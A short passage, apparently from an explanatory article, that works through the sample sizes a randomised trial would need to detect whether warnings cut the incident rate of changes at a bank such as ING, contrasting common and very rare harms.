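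At the bank, such a trial would be fairly quick. If warnings reduced the incident rate by a third, from 2.4% to 1.6%, a trial with about 4,800 changes in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ING makes that many changes in a few weeks. If the harm happened only once in 10,000 uses, the trial would need about 1.2 million uses in each half to have the same chance of detecting a one-third reduction.
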